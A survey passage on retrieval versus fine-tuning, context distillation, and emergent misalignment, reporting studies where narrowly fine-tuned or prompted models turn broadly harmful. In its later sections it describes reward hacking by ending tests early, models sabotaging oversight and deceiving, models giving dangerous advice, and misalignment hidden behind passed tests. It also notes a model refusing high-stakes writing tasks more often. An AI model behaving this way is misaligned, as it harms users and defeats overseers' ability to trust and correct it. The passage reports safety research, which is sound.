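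In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to calculate a good vector for each question. Searching with these question vectors found at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all of 20 datasets. The models that turn questions into vectors rarely found more than 50%, even after fine-tuning, so the document vectors allow better retrieval than these models learned to achieve.

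Most of the fine-tuned models learned their training questions but failed to generalise. On LIMIT, one model found every relevant profile for the training questions but only 6.8% for new ones, although all of those profiles had appeared in training. A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, found 99.8%. It can match the words "Hawaiian pizza" in a question directly to the same words in a profile, so its inductive bias suits the task. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank documents correctly, while multi-vector embeddings could be much smaller.

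A bias that suits one collection can fail on another. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the liked things with synonyms in the small version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 39%.

If a collection is small, putting all of it in the prompt may work better than searching it. Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions into a single prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. The shop's returns policy would fit easily into a modern context window.

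### When the document and the weights disagree

A retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should usually follow the document if it is newer, but if the document is wrong, the model will repeat the error.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models false statements about 450 subjects, such as the wrong director for a film. With only the false statement in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had answered the question before seeing the statement, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, all five followed the false statement between 6% and 71% of the time. A system's instructions can therefore affect the answer as much as the choice of model does.

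Once a model had committed to an answer, it was also more likely to follow the false statement when the subject was obscure. Llama 4 Maverick did so 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 53.8% for the most famous. A Bayesian learner would behave roughly this way if it had a stronger prior for facts it had seen more often. Deferring to a document about an obscure film is often sensible, so a high rate of following isn't necessarily a fault.

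Earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when a document contradicts it. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the documents were made. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

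Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer without a document, then added a plausible document that supported a wrong answer. With the researchers' own documents, about health, economics and psychology, the models usually gave the wrong answer. Across all the datasets in the multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a user who doesn't see the reasoning may never learn that the model detected the conflict.

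In realistic writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes ones more often than the other models did, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the false claim. Whoever can edit the memory store has a lot of influence over the answers. This is useful when the shop changes its returns period, but a planted or outdated page can also mislead customers without any warning from the model.

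### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on events from 2024, after the models' pretraining data ended. Each question required combining several facts and had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 27.6% | 27.8% |
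| Training on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% |
| Retrieving from the articles | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% |

The last row doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better way to add knowledge. The training and test questions came from different language models but covered the same events, so the training questions could reveal facts needed for the test. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the models with retrieval got only three worked examples in the prompt.

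These results may understate how well training on the articles can work. The researchers used the articles as they were written, without the rewording that made facts usable in the experiments on biographies. Their default settings also cut training sequences to 300 tokens, although the articles came in chunks of 1,000, so the models may not have seen all of the text. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on several wordings of each article and give the retrieval system the same practice questions.

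Retrieval's advantage over training on raw text matches older results. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which retrieval also did better, and another in which retrieval and fine-tuning worked well together. Combining them makes sense because fine-tuning can teach a model how to use the documents it receives, while the facts stay in the store, where someone can correct them.

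## Can what is learned in context be moved into the weights?

A model that uses a retrieved document has to reread it for every question. If a developer could move the document's effect into the weights, the model could answer without rereading it, perhaps while keeping the flexible generalisation of in-context learning. A short algebraic argument suggests that moving the effect into the weights should be easy.

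### A prompt as a change to the weights

In each transformer block, attention gathers information from the prompt and passes it to a feed-forward layer, which begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose this input is $a$ without the prompt and $a + d$ with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing the prompt and adding the following matrix to $W$ gives exactly the same output:

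$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $Wd$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + d)$. The matrix has rank one, which means it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$, then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = a + d$$

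This doesn't make in-context learning a kind of fine-tuning. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that the network has learned anything. The matrix also depends on the query, because $a$ and $d$ do. Suppose the same prompt has these effects on three queries:

| Input without the prompt | Change the prompt makes | Change from the best single matrix |
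|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) |

The matrix calculated for the first query has no effect on the second. No single matrix can be right for all three, because the third input is the sum of the first two, so its change would have to be the sum of theirs, (1, 1). The matrix with the smallest total squared error is off by 1/3 on every number. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every block and every position in the text, but each position needs its own matrix.

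A compromise matrix can still be useful. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) calculated one for each layer of Gemma 3 1B, together with a fixed vector much like the function vectors described earlier. With ten examples per task, the patched model added or multiplied lists of numbers as well without the instruction as the original model did with it. It named 47.6% of countries' capitals correctly, compared with 79.0% for the prompted model. It also learned 32 invented dictionary entries with 91% accuracy, but did much worse when the questions were worded differently from the wording used to calculate the patch, much like a model fine-tuned on a single wording.

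### Training a model to match its prompted self

Most practical methods use gradient training instead of solving for a patch:

| Method | What goes in | What training does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | A context and answers written with its help | Makes the model without the context predict like the model with it | New weights |
| On-policy self-distillation | A context and answers the model wrote without it | The same | New weights |
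| Test-time training | Examples related to the current question | Fine-tunes the model just before it answers | The answer, and the new weights if the developer keeps them |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with examples | Prompts that contain worked examples | Improves the answers the model gives after reading them | New weights, with examples still in the prompt |

In context distillation, the model with the context is the teacher and the model without it is the student. If the returns policy is in the prompt, the teacher might give "no" a probability of 95% when a customer asks about day 31, while the student gives it 40%. Training moves the student towards 95%. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise

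$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the context and $y$ is an answer written by the student. Older versions use answers from the teacher and usually put the two distributions in the opposite order.

In one set of experiments, the contexts were lessons a model had written after earlier attempts at similar problems. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are puzzles played on a grid.

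| Task and model | No context | Context in the prompt | Distilled on teacher's answers | Distilled on student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The distilled models did better than the prompted ones. *UniSD* (2026) found a similar advantage across six benchmarks, where its distilled model averaged 73.3 and the best prompted version 69.0. But the distilled models in the table had trained on about 6,400 problems of the same kind as the test, while the prompted ones had only the written lessons. Their lead may therefore come from practice, and it doesn't show that a distilled lesson can be applied as flexibly to new uses as one in the prompt.

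New facts are a better test. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. Some test questions asked about an event directly, while others required using that knowledge indirectly, for example to name the countries that needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

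| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Here self-distillation generalised almost as well as learning in context. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It also depends on how well the model learns in context, because the teacher gets its knowledge from the context. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with seven billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. Students can also pick up the teacher's habits, and some began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

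However, indirect questions are easier than strict reversals. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained models to reason about facts in their weights by proposing possible names and then recalling what they had learned about each. This helped on the original reversal data, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. The earlier remedy of adding inferences to the training data failed completely on new kinds of knowledge structure.

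### When the student never gets started

Training on the student's own answers reduces forgetting, as the comparison with reinforcement learning showed, but it can be ineffective on problems the student cannot yet solve. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected maths problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher could solve some of them with its context. Training on the teacher's answers improved the student substantially, while training on the student's own answers hardly helped. For problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time, training on its own answers worked better.

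To find out why, Hao and colleagues taught models invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Training on the teacher's answers worked quickly at every length. When the student trained on its own answers, it learned the shortest facts first and the longest last. The teacher's correction of the second token is useful only if the student got the first token right, so the student has to learn the answer more or less in order. Facts such as the name of a country are short, which may also explain why self-distillation worked on the disasters even though the original model could answer none of the questions.

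Their solution is to find the part of the student's answer that went wrong and have the teacher rewrite only that part. This improved results by 5.65% on maths and 2.65% on coding compared with the strongest alternatives. Karan and colleagues also combine outside knowledge with familiar wording, but they rewrite whole expert solutions in the model's own style. On chemistry, their method beat self-distillation both at learning the new task and at keeping old abilities.

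A simpler form of distillation trains on ordinary text. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) presents 75 invented news items with 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least three billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The researchers then had each model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its prompt. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers nearly closed the gap in maths and coding for the larger models, but helped less with discoveries, records and world events.

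Park and colleagues had to leave the news itself out of the training conversations. When they put it before the questions, the models learned almost nothing. The news makes the answer easy to predict, so there is little error for training to correct, as with repeated paraphrases. Training on a textbook that states a definition and then uses it for a whole chapter could have the same problem.

Moving information into the weights can also make the model worse at using it in the prompt. In many of the training runs by Park and colleagues, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell while accuracy without it rose, though longer training often reversed the fall. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that restoring the context after distillation can reduce accuracy. Adding a training objective that encourages the model to answer the same way with and without the context reduced this harm in 12 of 14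 set-ups, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. A shop that distils its returns policy into a model but keeps the policy in the prompt as a safeguard therefore has reason to test the distilled model with that prompt.

Each new context also needs its own round of training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) proposes training a single mapping that converts contexts into a reusable form, so that a new document doesn't require another round.

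### Training for a single question

Test-time training fine-tunes the model for the question it is about to answer, which requires extra training. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) notes that in-context learning often takes less compute than fine-tuning when there is little data, but not when there is a lot. The number of token comparisons in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so ten times as many examples need about a hundred times as many comparisons, while fine-tuning on them takes only ten times as much compute.

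Whether such training generalises like context depends on the task. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear regression and gave it the same examples either in its prompt or as training data for its feed-forward weights. Its error on the query fell similarly in both cases, and training changed the weights in directions similar to those calculated from the identity. With ordinary language, the results are less favourable. In the earlier news experiment with LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning on so few examples was usually worse than in-context learning. A test-time update is still a gradient update, so it probably has the same trouble with reversed facts unless the retrieved examples state them in the direction the question requires.

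### Training the model to use its examples

A model fine-tuned on prompts that contain examples still gets examples at test time, so the training supplements the context rather than replacing it. This combination was the most accurate on average in the earlier comparison by Bornschein and colleagues, and it can also need less data than ordinary fine-tuning. In one task, the model had to read 20 binary digits and report after each one whether the running total was even or odd. With 300 examples in its prompt, Gemma 2 27B got barely 2% of the sequences right. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, and the combination needed about 30. On translation into English, which the model already did well, both kinds of fine-tuning gave slightly worse results than in-context learning alone.

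The choice of examples affects whether the model goes on using them. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models to translate English into four languages and tested each on two kinds of text. They compared three ways of choosing the examples for the training prompts:

| Examples in training prompts | With a close match in the test prompt | Without a close match |
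|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak, often worse than fine-tuning without examples | Good |
| The most similar available | Good | Weak |
| A mixture | Best or nearly best | Good |

When the examples in the prompt are random, they rarely help during training, so the model learns to rely on its weights. If all the examples are similar to the test sentence, copying from them often works, so training does less to teach the model the task or how to check which example is relevant. The mixture included prompts with random examples, with similar examples, and with one similar example among random ones. Some prompts also contained a paraphrase of the sentence to translate, with its correct translation. In the Omniglot experiments, networks trained from scratch showed a similar competition between using the prompt and relying on the weights.

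Malu and colleagues tracked both kinds of learning during training. Use of the context declined steadily with random examples but stayed the same or increased with the mixture, while in-weights learning developed almost as well with the mixture as with random examples. But their measure of in-weights learning compares the model's answers with and without random examples, so a model that ignored its prompt would score highly even if it had learned nothing about the task. The accuracy results are better evidence that the mixture preserves both kinds of learning.

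### Memories that learn while reading

Some architectures make gradient updates part of ordinary reading. In linear attention, the memory is a matrix $M$ that adds up $v_i k_i^\top$ for every token, where $k_i$ is the token's key and $v_i$ its value. A gradient rule first checks what the memory already returns for that key, then corrects the error:

$$M \leftarrow M - \eta\,(Mk - v)\,k^\top$$

Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for the returns period, and the text gives it first as 30 days and later as 14. Linear attention adds the two values and outputs 44. With $\eta = 1$, the gradient rule outputs 14, because the second update replaces the first value.

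*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole model as a set of such learning processes running at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward weights stop changing after training. The paper's architecture, Hope, has feed-forward memories that update at several speeds in between, so that fast ones adapt to recent text and slow ones keep information for longer. It also includes a component that learns to change its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on language modelling, long texts, learning new languages and answering questions about new documents.

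A memory of this kind doesn't automatically generalise the way attention over a prompt does. If it stores a description under the key for a name, searching with the description finds little unless the description's key is similar to the name's, which is the reversal curse again. But the outer training can teach the network to store a fact under several keys, and a model that keeps some ordinary attention can still attend to the text itself. These architectures therefore make the distinction between context and weights less clear, but they don't determine which generalisations the model will favour.

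### Choosing between context and weights

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to decide where new data should go. They measure how many bits the data save when the model predicts the answers to held-out questions. On average, the saving is

$$\text{saving} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

Prior repair is the benefit of learning which answers are common in general, and decoding loss is the stored information that the model fails to use. Suppose a fact has eight equally likely values and the model starts by giving each the same probability. A prompt that states the fact contains three bits of information about it. If the model then gives the right value a probability of only one half, it has used two of those bits, and the third is decoding loss.

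The equation limits how much each route can save, because a prompt can't supply information that doesn't fit in the context window, and a fine-tune can't store more than its trainable weights can hold. If one route already saves more than the other's limit, the other doesn't need testing. This rule settled 25 of 64 comparisons on a small regression transformer, all correctly. In-context learning won by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per test block when the examples fitted in the window. Fine-tuning overtook it at 128 total examples when the window held eight, and at 256 when the window held 16. Calculating these limits requires knowing exactly how much information the examples contain, which is possible only with specially designed data.

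For real data, Chlon and Huang compare learning curves and then run a test that works like two series of bets. One starts with a stake of 1 and bets, for each held-out question, that context will predict the answer better than fine-tuning. The other bets on fine-tuning. If context is no better, the first stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, so the developer can stop as soon as it does. In 64,000 runs comparing GPT-2's use of its prompt with fine-tuning, the test picked the better method 61,948 times and the worse one four times.

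Whether learning in context or training the weights works better can depend on the number of examples. In predicting air pressure around aircraft wings, a model that read example designs in its context did better with few examples, but a separate network trained on the same designs had overtaken it by 128. At that point, the trained network needed 2.34 bits per pressure value and the in-context model needed 3.65. Because these were different models, the gap may not be due only to how they learned from the examples.

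The method compares prompting and fine-tuning only on held-out questions from the same task as the data. If a shop tests its assistant only on ordinary questions about returns, the learning curves can show which approach answers those questions better, but not which would handle repairs sensibly.

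## When a narrow lesson changes wider behaviour, does the route of learning matter?

A narrow lesson can change how a model behaves on subjects that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

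### The original experiment

The main test asks eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judges the answers. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

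| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The educational and insecure datasets contain the same answers, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The requests must matter too.

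Other faults in training data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and every dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after similar training, up from less than 5%. The rate varied greatly between questions and was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data.

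### A character the model already knows?

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on a narrow fault strengthens one of these personas. A Bayesian example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a learner starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is helpful, 1.6% that it is malicious in general, and 0.4% that it is harmless except for writing insecure code. A helpful assistant writes insecure code by mistake 1% of the time, and the other two always write it. Three examples of insecure code almost rule out the helpful assistant. The other two possibilities fit the examples equally well and keep their ratio of four to one, so the probability of general malice rises to 80%.

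If the users had asked for insecure code, all three assistants would have written it. The examples would then be no evidence against the helpful assistant, and its probability would stay at 98%. Wang and colleagues describe a similar process in fine-tuning, although fine-tuning doesn't calculate these probabilities. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss by making the faulty answers more likely, and it also makes the persona's other habits more likely.

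To look for such personas, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features people can try to interpret. They examined the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features that had increased most after training on bad data. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

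In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether fine-tuning needs these features. Removing a small set of persona directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow fault, so misalignment may have disappeared only because the intervention prevented that learning.

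Fine-tuned models don't behave badly everywhere, as a model with a single evil persona presumably would. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer in each case and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, both of which make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

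Li and colleagues also rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, which halved the misalignment on average. They then took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction linked to misalignment in its activations, which cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. But removing from the same model the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. If both datasets had strengthened the same persona, removing either direction should have helped.

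The type of task affects how bad behaviour spreads more than the topic does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers from 12 combinations of three topics and four tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine, for example, would tend to be worse at tutoring in finance than at criticising medical texts.

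These findings count against one persona that takes over completely, but personas could also depend on context, much as a person can be honest at home and dishonest at work. The persona account better explains why a narrow fault spreads at all, while similarity to the training data better predicts where it will appear. The exact rates deserve some caution, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The effect seemed easy to reverse, but much less so when they controlled for answer length. It can also change direction between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints.

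### Misconduct from rewards

Fine-tuning data can contain hints about who wrote it. If the bad answers came from a model pretending to be incompetent or malicious, the model trained on them might learn more from their style than from their errors. Reinforcement learning removes this source of hints, because the model being trained writes its own answers and receives only a score.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car maintenance. The model still became misaligned in many of these set-ups, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". A version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard one. This difference did not appear when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, with and without safety training,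 on bad answers. The results fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning mostly reweights what a model already does, so its starting behaviour matters more.

Reward hacking happens in ordinary training, whereas a grader that rewards bad advice is artificial. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a test program early so that the test counts as passed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to do this in the company's real coding environments also engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

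Reward hacking doesn't always spread this far. Wang and colleagues found that it made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but the model scored zero on their main misalignment test. In attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result, open-weight models have often hacked their rewards but shown little or inconsistent wider misconduct. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models first learned about the hacks from synthetic documents or their prompts, a step that some later experiments left out. If so, Anthropic's models learned the lesson partly from text rather than from rewards alone.

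### Eight bad examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues first reported that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without any change to the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the presentation of such examples matters. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by an unrelated question. The same advice, word for word, appeared either as the assistant's answers to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents to consult.

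Across 64 questions and ten different sets of examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with the first version for money and 31.6 points higher for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The difference remained on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger and crime. After reading the reckless answers presented as its own, Gemini told a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off their social support.

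The effect was even larger when Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue the style and attitude of the financial documents, which raised misalignment from zero to 68.0%. The same instruction with harmless documents had no effect, so the context had to both contain bad behaviour and encourage the model to continue it. This resembles the earlier result in which models saw prompts where every label was "cat" and continued the pattern instead of answering the question.

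Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open-weight models didn't follow the pattern consistently even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened with more examples as refusals became more common.

### Bad advice from a search

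Most studies of poisoned documents test whether a document changes one particular answer or action. Liu and colleagues also tested whether retrieved material changes wider behaviour. They built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and gave Gemini the eight best matches for each question.

| Gemini's answers | Documents as evidence | Told to continue their style |
|---|---|---|
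| Unsafe answers to questions about money | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Unsafe answers to questions about sports | 2.6% | 54.5% |
| Misaligned answers to the wider set, with financial documents | 0% | 4.5% |

The last difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Retrieval therefore caused problems mostly on the topic of the documents, and only when the prompt asked the model to imitate them. This is one study of one model, and it was a milder test than eight bad examples in a row because the search returned both good and bad advice.

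Where the text came from also affected some models. Grok often continued bad advice from its own earlier turns when told to, but almost never did so when the same advice came from a tool. Gemini continued it in both cases. A system message telling Gemini to treat the material as untrusted evidence cut its misalignment from 40–56% to zero. A shop's AI assistant might therefore be safer if its software clearly labels old replies as documents instead of inserting them as if the assistant had written them.

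### How fair are these comparisons?

The rates for different routes can't be compared directly, because the experiments differ in much more than the route:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed besides the method |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or documents in the prompt (Liu and colleagues) | Model and harmful answers | The task implied by the prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues) | Some subjects | Model and answers |
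| Fine-tuning or eight examples in the prompt (Li and colleagues) | Model and test questions | Content and number of examples |
| Fine-tuning or distillation on the same answers (Askin and colleagues) | Model, teacher and answers | Amount of information from the teacher |

Li and colleagues come closest to comparing learning from context with learning from weight training. The answers of four models averaged 27.7 out of 100 (higher is worse) after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 17.5 with eight evil answers in the prompt. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts close to the insecure code, while the prompted models on average did the opposite. This is weak evidence that the two routes generalise differently, because the prompted models saw answers to open questions instead of insecure code, so there was no reason to expect them to behave worst near code.

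The comparison by Askin and colleagues has better controls, though both of its methods change the weights. They made one copy of a model misaligned and used it to teach another copy through answers to harmless questions. The student became more misaligned when it learned to match all the teacher's next-token probabilities than when it trained only on the words the teacher chose. Misalignment also spread when the student wrote the answers itself and the teacher only scored its tokens, even though training on a model's own answers can reduce forgetting.

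None of these studies gave one model the same faulty examples both in its prompt and through fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used advice from datasets that other researchers had used for fine-tuning, but they didn't fine-tune Gemini on it. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that misalignment can spread by several routes, but not which spreads it most.

### The same answers with a different request

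Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the idea behind the educational control. A developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

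The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. Repeated paraphrases of a fact may teach a model less for the same reason.

Two further results support this explanation. An instruction that mentioned coding but not the hidden errors gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that someone named Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked almost as well as asking for Spanish directly. A companion paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect better, so developers can compare candidate instructions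 before training.

However, inoculation may leave the behaviour tied to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after it was trained on the educational data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler from 90 examples about his life, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. The training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in many answers.

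The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed it to do so. When the test repeated this instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including another model's reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

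This may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic, where it cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Those models trained on their own answers and reasoning, and the tests did not include the inoculation prompt. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

### What a passed test is worth

Mixing in good data can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

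When a model passes a test after one kind of learning, that is weak evidence of how a model will behave after another kind. Suppose some of a shop's old replies to customers wrongly refuse refunds. The shop fine-tunes an assistant on them, and it passes a standard set of safety questions. If the shop later switches to a newer model and puts the same replies in the prompt as examples, the earlier result gives little reason to trust the new assistant. It may continue a pattern that the old assistant showed only in certain contexts. The shop would need to test the new assistant with the prompts, documents and tools it will use, and include unrelated questions written in the style of the old replies.
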